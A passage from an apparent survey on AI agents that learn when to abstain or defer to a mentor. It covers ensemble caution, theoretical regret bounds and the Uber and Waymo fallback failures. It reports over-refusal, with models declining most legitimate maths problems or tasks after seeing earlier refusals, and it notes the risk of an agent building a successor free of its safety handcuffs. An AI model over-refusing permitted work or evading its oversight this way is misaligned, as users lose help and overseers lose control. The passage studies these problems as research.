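In all these methods, the designer chooses the cautious action, which is either to quit or to reply "I don't know". In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) built agents that work out for themselves which actions are cautious.

The method first trains many neural networks to predict the reward for each action in familiar situations. The networks start from different random values, so their predictions tend to differ in new situations, though they are similar in situations like those in training. The method then repeatedly draws $N$ of these networks, averages the $k$ predictions that are worst for the agent's current policy, and adjusts the policy to do better under that average. With $k = N$, the agent plans for the average prediction, and with $k = 1$ and $N = 20$, it plans for something close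 to the worst case.

In the first test, the agent sees a handwritten digit and picks one of eleven actions. Ten of them name a digit and earn 1 if correct, and the eleventh always earns 0.25. Suppose the agent then sees a picture of a shoe, and five networks predict rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 for calling it an 8. The average is 0.4, which is more than 0.25, so an agent that plans for the average calls it an 8. An agent that plans for the worst case picks the eleventh action, because every network predicts 0.25 for it and the lowest prediction for calling the shoe an 8 is 0. The agent prefers the eleventh action because its reward is predictable, even though nobody has labelled it as safe.

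When the 1-of-20 version of the agent worked out its policy for one unfamiliar picture at a time, it chose the eleventh action for 89% of clothing pictures and 68% of letters. The letters it tried to read as digits were mostly ones that look like digits, such as "o" and "s". On familiar digits, it chose the eleventh action less than 2% of the time. When it had to find one policy for all the new pictures together, it chose the eleventh action less often, for up to 29% of clothing pictures and 3% to 6% of letters.

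Another test had no generally safe action. Naming a higher digit brought a larger reward if it was right and a larger penalty if it was wrong. On unfamiliar pictures, the cautious agents chose lower digits, which carried smaller penalties. The researchers also added a help action that was useful only when a signal showed that help was available. The cautious agents used it often when the signal was on and never when it was off.

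In a simple driving game, obstacles appeared only beside the road during training but on the road in the test. Agents that planned for the average still drove at almost full speed. More cautious agents drove more slowly and hit obstacles less often. Their training had included no collisions on the road, but some of their networks predicted that one would be as bad as a collision beside the road.

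This caution depends on the networks disagreeing in the right places. If every network had predicted that obstacles on the road were harmless, the agent would have driven on at full speed, much as the networks in the CoinRun ensemble probably agreed on running to the right. The agent also needs enough training data to learn which rewards are reliable. When rewards were slightly noisy, planning for the worst case produced extra caution with 10% of the digit images but not with 1%. The method also requires the agent to know exactly how its actions change the world, so that it is uncertain only about rewards, and to store a separate policy for each state. Mohammedalamen and colleagues present these requirements as obstacles to using the method on more complicated tasks.

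### Agents that decline too often

An agent that stops whenever it can will make few mistakes, so a low error rate alone is not evidence of good judgement. A model trained with R-Tuning declined a moderate 18.5% of the factual questions above. On grade-school mathematics problems, it declined 91.3% and got 2.4% right, although it had solved 83% before the training. A model trained with TruthRL declined 2.7% of these problems and got 84.6% right. The R-Tuning model was trained with fixed labels on factual questions, and it seems to have extended "I don't know" to mathematics, which it knew well.

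Faulty scoring can have the same effect. When Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that checked TruthRL's answers with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model declined about 96% of the questions and got almost none right. The checker probably rejected many correct answers because of their wording. If so, most of the model's answers would have been scored as wrong during training, making declining the best policy.

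A large loss for errors can also stop a model from learning the task. On logic puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues found that a model trained with $\lambda = 20$ learned to decline every puzzle. Answering would have been worthwhile only if the model were right more than 95% of the time, and a model that never answers cannot learn to become that accurate. The model with $\lambda = 10$ nearly did the same, declining 97% of the easier puzzles after 80 training steps. By step 300 it declined only 10% of them, while still declining more than 95% of the hard ones. Starting with a small loss and raising it as the model improves might keep it from declining everything, though Mohamadi and colleagues did not report testing this.

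Agents can start to refuse too often without any training. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) placed examples of earlier refusals in an agent's history and then gave it legitimate tasks. After 20 examples, Llama 3.1 8B refused 14.8% of the tasks, up from none. Gemma4-4B's refusal rate rose from 15.7% to 20.8%, while Qwen3-30B's stayed below 1%. An agent that has rightly declined several requests in one session may therefore start to decline others it should carry out.

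An agent can get better at declining infeasible tasks without completing fewer feasible ones. In *HERA*, Luo, Wen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly revised an agent's harness, the software that connects a language model to its tools and instructions. For these revisions, they used pairs of feasible and infeasible tasks built around the agent's earlier failures. On new tasks, the agent correctly declined 83.3% of the infeasible ones, up from 61.7%, and completed 76.7% of the feasible ones, up from 68.3%.

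## Proofs about agents that can ask a mentor

Experiments show how often an agent defers at the right moments in the situations researchers tested, but they can't guarantee that it will do so in a situation nobody foresaw, where one mistake may be irreparable. Several theorists have therefore looked for conditions under which an agent provably learns to do well without making irreparable mistakes. Their agents can ask a mentor, an expert whose performance is often the standard for judging the agent's.

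### The two-door problem

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues explain the difficulty using what they call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. In a simple version, an agent must go through one of two identical-looking doors and can never come back. Behind one door it earns a reward of 1 at every step, and behind the other it earns nothing.

Suppose the agent picks the left door with probability $x$ and then lives for $T$ steps. If the good door is on the right, it loses $xT$ on average compared with an agent that chose correctly. If the good door is on the left, it loses $(1-x)T$. Whatever $x$ is, one of these losses is at least $T/2$.

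Theorists call this gap regret. It is the difference between the reward the agent earns and what some reference policy would have earned. Here it grows in proportion to time, so the agent does no better on average over a long run than a short one. More memory or computing power wouldn't help, because the agent can learn which door is bad only by going through one.

If a mentor knows which door is good, the agent can ask once, follow the answer and have no regret. The mentor provides information that the agent could otherwise get only by taking the risk.

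Most reinforcement learning theory assumes this problem away. Some proofs assume that the agent is returned to its starting point at regular intervals, and others that it can get from any state to any other. A less obvious approach is to compare the agent only with what was still possible after its own mistakes. By that measure, an agent behind the bad door has no further regret, because every action there is equally useless. Kosoy (2019) points out in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms designed to meet such standards in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they explore at random. That is unacceptable for a surgical robot or a spacecraft if no simulation is accurate enough to train it in.

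### Delegating to an advisor who avoids traps

Since 2017, Kosoy had been developing an alternative in which the agent can delegate any action to an advisor (the equivalent of a mentor). Kosoy's 2019 paper proves a limit on regret in worlds that contain traps.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses. Each one describes how the world responds to actions and how the advisor behaves in that world. Under every hypothesis, the advisor has to meet two conditions:

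- It never takes an action that lowers the reward obtainable in the long run, such as entering a trap.
- In every state, it takes a best long-run action with a probability above some fixed number $\epsilon$.

The advisor must therefore know where the traps are, but it doesn't have to be good at the task.

At regular intervals, the agent samples a hypothesis from its current beliefs and starts following the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it still considers possible. If the advisor would never take that action under even one of them, the action might be a trap, so the agent delegates. It then updates its beliefs using the advisor's choice and what happened next.

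In the two-door problem, the agent has one hypothesis that the left door is good and another that the right door is good. Suppose it samples the first and is about to go left. Under the second hypothesis, the advisor would never go left, so the agent delegates, and the advisor's choice shows which hypothesis is true.

With this rule alone, an agent could keep delegating because of hypotheses that are almost certainly false. It therefore drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a small threshold $\eta$. It could drop the true hypothesis this way, but with $N$ hypotheses the chance of that is at most $\eta(N-1)$.

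The guarantee depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Let $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly the number of future steps that matter to an agent with discount factor $\gamma$. Kosoy shows that, with suitable settings, regret grows no faster than $H^{3/4}$ and the number of delegations very likely grows no faster than about $H^{1/4}$. If $H$ grows 10,000-fold, the limit on regret rises by a factor of 1,000 and the limit on delegations by a factor of about 10. The limit on regret per step therefore falls to a tenth of its earlier value, and the limit on the share of steps delegated falls to about a thousandth.

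Delegations stay rare because each one is informative. The agent delegates only when its remaining hypotheses disagree about what the advisor might do, so the advisor's choice is expected to reduce its uncertainty by at least a certain amount, proportional to $\eta\epsilon$. Its initial uncertainty is $\ln N$, so the expected number of delegations is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta\,\epsilon}.$$

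Always delegating can leave this agent with high regret, even though delegation carries no penalty, because Kosoy compares the agent with the best possible policy and the advisor's policy may be far worse. Suppose one of ten slot machines pays 1 at every play and the others pay nothing. None of them is a trap, so an advisor that picks machines at random meets both conditions. An agent that always delegates earns 0.1 per play on average, so its regret grows by 0.9 per play forever. Kosoy's agent would find the machine that pays and keep using it.

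If the advisor always took the best action, an agent that always delegated would have no regret, and only the separate limit on delegations would rule out that strategy. A designer could also penalize the agent for each delegation. The total penalty would grow no faster than the number of delegations, so it would not change how quickly the combined loss grows.

The proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. The upper bound on regret also grows faster than the number of hypotheses, so with 100 times as many hypotheses it is more than 1,000 times as large. The designer also has to choose the settings in advance for a particular $H$.

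### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, removed the restriction to finite lists. Their agent can consider infinitely many models of the world, including models in which the next event depends on everything that has happened so far. It ranks the models by their current probability and takes them from the top until their combined probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest.

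Suppose an agent has two models. Under both, staying in its usual corridor has a value of 0.6. Under the first model, which has a probability of 0.9, opening an unfamiliar door has a value of 0.9. Under the second, which has a probability of 0.1, opening the door ends all reward. With $\beta = 0.95$, the agent considers both models. The worst-case value is 0.6 for the corridor and 0 for the door, so it stays in the corridor. With $\beta = 0.8$, it would consider only the first model and open the door.

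To decide whether to defer, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random from its current beliefs and calculates what that mentor would earn in that world. It defers if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin. Suppose the agent is sure the mentor would open the door, and the margin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The agent draws the first model with probability 0.9, and the margin is below the difference of 0.3 with probability 0.15. At each step, the agent therefore defers with probability $0.9 \times 0.15$, about 14%.

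If the mentor opens the door and the rewards continue, this refutes the second model. The agent now values the door at 0.9 even in the worst case and can go through it without help. The mentor no longer has an advantage there, so the agent has no reason to defer. Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and the probability of deferring falls to zero, but they don't show how quickly this happens.

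The agent also defers whenever its worst-case value is zero. This happens when every available action leads to no further reward under some model the agent still considers plausible, which is likely in an entirely new situation.

The same reasoning works for dangers that the designer hasn't listed. For any event that has not yet happened, the agent has a model that matches the true world exactly until the event occurs and predicts zero reward from then on. This model and the true one have made the same predictions so far, so observations can't have changed their relative likelihood. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent will keep considering this model and avoid causing the event.

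Let $w_E$ be the probability that the agent initially gives to the gloomy model for event $E$. Over the agent's whole lifetime, the chance that it causes $E$ before the mentor does is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

If $w_E$ is one in a million, keeping this chance below 1% requires $\beta$ to be within $10^{-8}$ of 1. The agent then has to consider many unlikely models, which makes it more cautious about harmless novelty too. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long period first, so the agent starts with better-informed beliefs.

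More pessimism doesn't turn the agent into a copy of the mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much as tails. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time. An observer will eventually be 99% sure that the choices don't come from a fair coin, whereas the mentor's choices alone would probably never have made an observer that sure.

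The theorem covers only the action that completes an event, so the example does not contradict it, even though the agent brings about an event that had not happened before. The agent's earlier choices can bring the observer close to 99%, and the mentor's next toss can complete the event. In a dangerous task, an agent could similarly create a situation in which an ordinary action by the mentor completes the disaster.

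### Golden Handcuffs

The pessimistic agent has to find the worst of many models at every step. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) get similar caution from an agent that simply maximises expected reward. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent starts out believing that rewards as low as $-L$ are possible, where $L$ is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it expects them to continue as long as it keeps to familiar behaviour. Trying something new might bring $-L$ and could improve its rewards only slightly.

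At each step, the agent calculates the expected value of acting as well as it can from there. If the value is $-1$ or lower, a mentor acts for that step. Suppose the agent expects the maximum reward of 1 unless a disaster brings $-L$ for ever, and gives the disaster a probability $p$. The value is then

$$(1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-L) = 1-(L+1)\,p,$$

so the mentor takes over if $p$ is at least $2/(L+1)$. With $L = 999$, that is a 0.2% chance of disaster.

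These safety handovers eventually stop, because their expected total has a limit that doesn't depend on how long the agent runs. The limit is proportional to $L$. The agent also hands over control at random times, so that it can learn good strategies it would be too cautious to try itself. At step $t$ it does this with probability $t^{-1/3}$, and a randomly chosen mentor then keeps control for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps.

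Ebtekar and Cohen prove one theorem about capability and one about safety. The capability theorem guarantees that the agent learns to do at least about as well as its best mentor. Over $T$ steps, the number of steps from which it would still do noticeably worse grows only slightly faster than $T^{2/3}$, so their share of the total shrinks.

However, the random handovers become rare very slowly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, at around step one million, the agent has a 1% chance of starting a handover at each step it controls, and each handover lasts about 230 steps. The mentors would therefore still be acting about 70% of the time. This would fall to about 26% after a billion steps and about 4% after a trillion. Ebtekar and Cohen expect minor variants to behave similarly, but a useful system would need a much less demanding schedule.

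The safety theorem guarantees that, if $L$ is large enough, the agent's own policy will never be the first to trigger an event that a short program can recognise. One of the mentors would have to trigger it first. If $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest such program, the requirement is

$$L \ge 2^{K+C},$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the event. Each extra bit in the description doubles the necessary $L$. Even with $C$ left out, an event that takes 100 bits to describe requires an $L$ of about $10^{30}$. A mentor would then have to take over if the agent saw a chance of disaster of just 2 in $10^{30}$.

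An $L$ above this minimum also protects against repeats of the event. If $L$ is 1,000 times the minimum, the event must have happened about three dozen times before the agent's own policy can trigger it. In Cohen and Hutter's theorem, a single occurrence ends the protection. The newer result also allows several mentors, and its safety guarantee doesn't depend on how complicated the true environment is.

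The agent treats good and bad novelty alike. If none of the mentors can reach a certain level of performance, and a short program can recognise that level, the theorem implies that the agent can't reach it either. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent could build a successor without the handcuffs. A mentor who took over from the original agent might then be unable to stop the successor.

### Learning from similar situations

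All these agents have to maintain probabilities for entire models of the world. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) replaced the models with a comparison between situations. At each step, every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's chance of survival is the product of these probabilities for the actions it takes. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own.

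They assume that what is safe in one situation is usually safe in a similar one, which they call local generalisation. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action $a$ in situation $s$, and let $\pi^m(s)$ be the mentor's action there. For any two situations $s$ and $s'$, the assumption is

$$\big|\,\mu(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu(s,\pi^m(s'))\,\big| \le G\,\lVert s-s'\rVert,$$

where $\lVert s-s'\rVert$ is the distance between the situations and $G$ is a constant. The left-hand side is how much the chance of safety changes if the agent does in $s$ what the mentor would do in $s'$.

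For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer, so the doctor's advice on one is a good guide to the other. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption would fail for a distance measure based on size alone. It would hold only for a measure that treated the two spots as very different.

Local generalisation limits the harm from a wrong guess but isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent whose questions become rare can still be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor would certainly avoid one. Their proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with one safe action and one slightly dangerous one, where knowing the safe action in one section provides no information about the others.

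Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions, with $G = 1$. The agent asks no questions in at least 90% of the sections, so it can only guess there and is wrong on about 450,000 steps. Under local generalisation, each wrong action can have an average chance of 1 in 40,000 of causing a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes is then about 11, and the chance of avoiding them all is roughly 1 in 77,000.

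Avoiding this result requires the mentor's behaviour to follow a pattern that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that this class is simple enough to be learnable in the usual theory. In the row of two-door problems, the mentor's choices follow no such pattern.

The method in the later paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, works as follows:

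1. A learning algorithm predicts what the mentor would do in the current situation.
2. The agent looks through the situations in which unfamiliarity has already led it to ask, and finds the nearest one where the mentor took the predicted action.
3. If that situation is further away than a set distance $\varepsilon$, the agent asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it.
4. Otherwise, the agent takes the predicted action.
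5. From time to time, it also asks at random in familiar situations, so that the learning algorithm can correct its predictions.

The prediction algorithm keeps the number of mistakes small, and the distance check limits the danger of each one. If the agent acts wrongly in a familiar situation, the extra risk is at most $G\varepsilon$. The longer the expected run, the smaller $\varepsilon$ has to be, and it must shrink faster than the number of mistakes grows.

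If a single number describes each situation, and we ignore constants and slowly growing factors, the agent makes about 10 mistakes over 10,000 steps. Each adds at most 0.01 to the risk, for a total of at most about 0.1. Over 100 million steps, it makes about 100 mistakes, each adding at most 0.0001, for a total of at most about 0.01. The limit on the total extra risk is therefore lower over more steps, even though the agent makes more mistakes.

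It matters that the total falls. Ordinary learning theory requires only that the average loss per step approach zero, but an average risk of 0.1% per step still makes a catastrophe almost certain over 10,000 steps.

### Earning reward as well as surviving

The earlier of the two papers covers only avoiding catastrophe. In the later one, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to agents whose actions change what they face next and that must also earn reward. They define regret as the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same state and run for $T$ steps. An agent that goes through the bad door while the mentor takes the good one therefore has a regret of almost $T$.

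The proof bounds this difference by splitting it into the loss from being in worse states than the mentor would have reached and the loss from acting worse than the mentor would in the agent's own states. These losses total at most $T+1$ times the total-risk figure from the catastrophe problem. If that figure is 0.01, the agent loses at most about 1% of the reward available over the whole run.

Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the number of questions both grow more slowly than the number of steps. Total regret can keep rising, but regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent asks both approach zero as the run gets longer. A single irreversible mistake can reduce the reward on every later step, so an agent with this guarantee must become very unlikely to make one. They believe this is the first such proof for worlds with irreversible actions and infinitely many states.

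How much more slowly the questions grow depends on $n$, the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The limits on regret and on questions both grow roughly as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}.$$

The table shows what this means for the share of steps on which the agent asks, again ignoring constants.

| Dimensions | 10,000 steps | 1 million steps | 100 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 1% |
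| 10 | 66% | 53% | 43% |
| 100 | 96% | 93% | 91% |

With ten dimensions, the run must be about four million times as long to halve this share. A camera image has far more than 100 dimensions, although a good summary of it might need fewer. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of recorded examples at the start, so that it doesn't have to ask questions across the whole space of situations.

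This agent never observes rewards, so it cannot learn that it could do better than the mentor. The other agents in these proofs can outperform their mentors.

The value of asking a mentor includes any improvement in the agent's later decisions. *Online Decision Mediation* (2022) studies this for a system that oversees a fallible person's decisions, for example in medical diagnosis. The system can accept each decision, replace it or ask an expert. Asking incurs a penalty, but it prevents an error on that case and provides the expert's choice as a new training example. A learning agent should therefore sometimes ask even when its own choice is probably good enough.

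### Assumptions about the mentor

The guarantees depend on how safe the mentor is. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error on each decision has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe over a million decisions, and an agent with no regret relative to that mentor has the same chance. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

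A mentor's mistake can also have lasting effects on a pessimistic agent. Once the mentor has caused an event, Cohen and Hutter's theorem no longer applies to that event, so the agent may cause it too. If the harm doesn't show up in the rewards, the agent may learn that the mentor's action is acceptable.

In one respect, the mentor in these proofs has an easier job than a supervisor who watches an agent and blocks its dangerous actions. The mentor only has to choose a safe action when asked, while the supervisor has to recognise every danger in time. Cohen and Hutter note that people may be good at avoiding trouble themselves but fail to notice that an agent's unusual sequence of actions is leading to it.

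But the mentor has to choose safely from whatever state the agent is in when it asks. Kosoy's conditions apply in every state, including those the advisor would never have entered on its own. For example, a good driver who avoids skids may be unable to recover from one. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge this problem and say that researchers need to study how feasible it is for mentors to remain safe when they take over in states that other policies' actions led to.

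### Recognising what is new, and computing the answer

The method based on similar situations requires the agent to measure the distance between situations perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has built. The novelty detectors in the CoinRun experiments, for example, did not detect a misplaced coin. If the distance measure misses an important difference, the agent acts without asking, and the limit on the harm from each mistake no longer holds.

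The agents that use probabilities don't need a measure of distance, but the true world must be among their models. Their safety theorems also cover only events that a program could recognise from the agent's history of actions, observations and rewards. Pessimism therefore can't protect an agent from a blind spot like the unseen ambulance, which doesn't appear in that history.

Computation is a further obstacle. No computer can run the Golden Handcuffs agent exactly, because it considers every computable environment. Cohen and Hutter's agent is practical only with a very simple set of models. The method of Plaut and colleagues needs far less computation, but it still keeps a weight for each policy in a collection that approximates all the policies the mentor might have. The collection can contain up to $(41T)^d$ policies, where $T$ is the number of steps and $d$ measures the complexity of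 the policy class. For $d = 3$ and 1,000 steps, that is about 69 trillion.

Ebtekar and Cohen see a possible way round this. Some research suggests that neural networks work well because they approximate the kind of ideal prediction the agent relies on. If so, existing training methods might be adapted to make a network pessimistic in the same way. They say experiments are needed to find out whether such an agent can be cautious enough to be safe and still capable enough to be useful.

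## Human fallbacks in self-driving cars

The mentor in these proofs answers as soon as the agent asks, and so did nearly every fallback in the experiments. The household robot's route planner, for example, had no other work to do, and the simulation waited for its next move. On a road, the fallback is a person who may be looking elsewhere or helping another car, and traffic keeps moving in the meantime. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, the person in the driver's seat was not watching the road. In San Francisco in 2025, remote staff received more requests than they could answer promptly.

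There is no evidence that Uber's or Waymo's cars learned when to defer by reinforcement learning. Uber's engineers designed fixed rules for the Tempe car. Waymo has described when its San Francisco cars ask for help, but not how it built or trained the system that makes that decision. The two cases are therefore evidence about human fallbacks but not about learned deferral policies.

### The Tempe crash

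On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo controlled by Uber's experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. An operator sat behind the wheel to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

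| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; expects her to stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
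| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second; gives no alert | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds its first alert and plans to slow down gradually | Has not taken control |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer, at 39 mph |

Each time the system reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing. Its designers had also not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The changing classifications were a sign of uncertainty, and a rule that responded to them might have alerted the operator several seconds earlier, though probably with more false alarms.

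Uber was worried about false alarms, so its system waited a second before responding to any emergency that needed hard braking. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the system didn't tell her when it began. After the delay, the system would brake if it could still avoid the collision within its braking limits. It would alert the operator only if it couldn't, while slowing the car gradually.

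About 19 minutes before the crash, the safety driver had taken control three seconds after an alert. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully about two seconds before impact. A driver who took three seconds to respond would have needed an alert about five seconds before impact, when the system had just classified the pedestrian as a stationary unknown object. If a person needs several seconds to respond, an agent that asks for help just before an irreversible step is asking too late.

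The car already had a faster fallback, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber had disabled it whenever Uber's own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

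### A person who is rarely needed stops watching

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She had completed this route 73 times with the system driving.

The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. It described such distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor an automated system too little because it seldom fails. One crash can't show how quickly attention declines, but the NTSB cites research from aviation, air traffic control and industrial monitoring that found the same effect, with people worse at detecting failures in systems that fail less often.

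This changes when the agent should defer. Suppose a person is right 95% of the time when she takes over promptly, but she does so in only two thirds of emergencies, and the rest end badly. Overall, she is right with probability of about 0.63. With $L = 1$ and $c = 0.2$, the agent should now call her only when its own chance of being right is below 0.53, instead of the 0.85 that would apply if she always took over promptly. A policy trained with an attentive expert would not make this adjustment.

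The person's reliability may also depend on how often the agent defers. An agent that learns to defer less often gives the person less reason to stay alert, so each handover may be less useful. Studies that measure people's performance during frequent, expected handovers can miss this effect.

About five months before the crash, Uber had removed the second operator from each car. Afterward it restored that role, installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds, and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. These measures may help keep operators attentive, but they make the fallback expensive.

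### The San Francisco power cut

Remote assistance is cheaper because one person can serve many cars, and regular requests keep that person occupied. According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports instead that 70 were on duty at any time.

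On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic signals across nearly a third of San Francisco. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote operator to confirm that they may proceed, then wait for an answer. Signals had been failing since about noon without causing the cars notable trouble, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal and answers took longer. Some cars stopped at junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 p.m.

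Waymo had 829 cars operating in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that counted as needing outside help. (KQED's figure of more than 1,500 confused robotaxis appears to count stops as cars.) In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest somebody had to retrieve it. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals.

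The cars also crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Requesting confirmation had made sense for a few cars but became a problem when hundreds did it at once. The company says it had introduced the requests as a precaution during early deployment and was now adapting them to its larger fleet.

CBS News reported instead that the cars lost contact with Waymo when the mobile network failed. Waymo's filing doesn't mention this and attributes the delays to the number of requests. Either way, the power cut affected both the cars' need for help and their access to it.

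### When every car asks at once

Suppose a company has 1,000 cars, each car asks for help once every 10 hours on average, and each answer takes 2 minutes. The fleet makes 100 requests an hour, which is 200 minutes of work, so the company needs about 3.3 operators on average.

If requests arrive independently, a modest reserve of operators is enough to prevent most delays. With ten operators, about one request in 400 has to wait, according to a standard queueing formula. But if one event makes every car request help at once, it creates 2,000 minutes of work. Even if no new requests arrived, ten operators would need 3 hours and 20 minutes to clear the queue, and 3.3 operators, the average requirement, would need 10 hours. Answering every request within ten minutes would take 200 operators, 60 times the average requirement.

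More generally, let $N$ be the number of cars, $\lambda$ the number of requests per car per hour, and $m$ the length of an answer in hours. A company that staffs for the average has $N\lambda m$ operators. If every car asks at once, the time to clear the queue is

$$\frac{Nm}{N\lambda m} = \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

The time needed to clear the queue does not depend on the fleet size or the length of an answer. If better software reduces requests from one per car every 10 hours to one every 100, and the company cuts its staff in proportion, clearing the queue takes 100 hours instead of 10. A lower deferral rate can therefore make a rare emergency worse.

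Waymo's actual staffing was higher than this average. If 70 operators were on duty and each answer took two minutes, they could answer one request from each of the 829 cars in about 24 minutes. With 20 on duty, it would take 83 minutes. However, a car that gets an answer may soon reach another dark signal and send another request.

Requests for remote assistance arrive together because the cars run the same software and encounter the same distribution shift. Stopped cars can also block one another, which creates more work for operators. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, operators may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately.

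Waymo's changes partly address this. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives every car there more context and reduces the number of requests. This in effect replaces hundreds of similar human decisions with one, but a mistake in that decision would affect hundreds of cars.

This remedy works only for events that the company has learned to recognise. In July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of Waymo cars (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). In November, several got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). A backlog of requests may not have caused either incident, but both show that a single event can still stop many cars.

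Experts disagree about the remedy. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the December problem looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, told CBS News that less human involvement would make the cars safer. The queue example suggests that relying on extra staff alone would be expensive, but reducing requests for help is safe only if the cars can handle the situation without it.

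### What the car does while it waits

The earlier formula for the value of deferring assumed that the fallback acts immediately. If an answer takes $D$ steps, the value becomes

$$Q(s,\text{defer}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{D-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^D V_{\text{fallback}}(s_D)\Big] - c,$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at each step of the wait, $s_D$ is the state when the answer arrives, and $V_{\text{fallback}}(s_D)$ is the reward to expect once the fallback takes over from there. The agent therefore needs a policy for waiting as well as a policy for deferring.

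Uber's car travelled about 19 metres towards the woman during the second in which it delayed braking. Waymo's cars stood still, which is usually safer but can do harm in a junction. San Francisco's mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

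A long wait can also cancel the benefit of asking. Suppose a car judges correctly whether to cross a dark junction 99% of the time, an operator does so 99.9% of the time, and $L = 99$. Asking then adds 0.9 to the expected reward, well above the 0.2 penalty for asking. If each minute of blocking the junction loses another 0.05, asking stops being worthwhile when the wait exceeds 14 minutes. With ten operators who each take two minutes to answer, that is a queue of 70 cars. A car can make this comparison only if it has an estimate of the wait. It could also ask before it reaches the junction and wait at the kerb, where a delay does less harm.

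### What standards and regulators require

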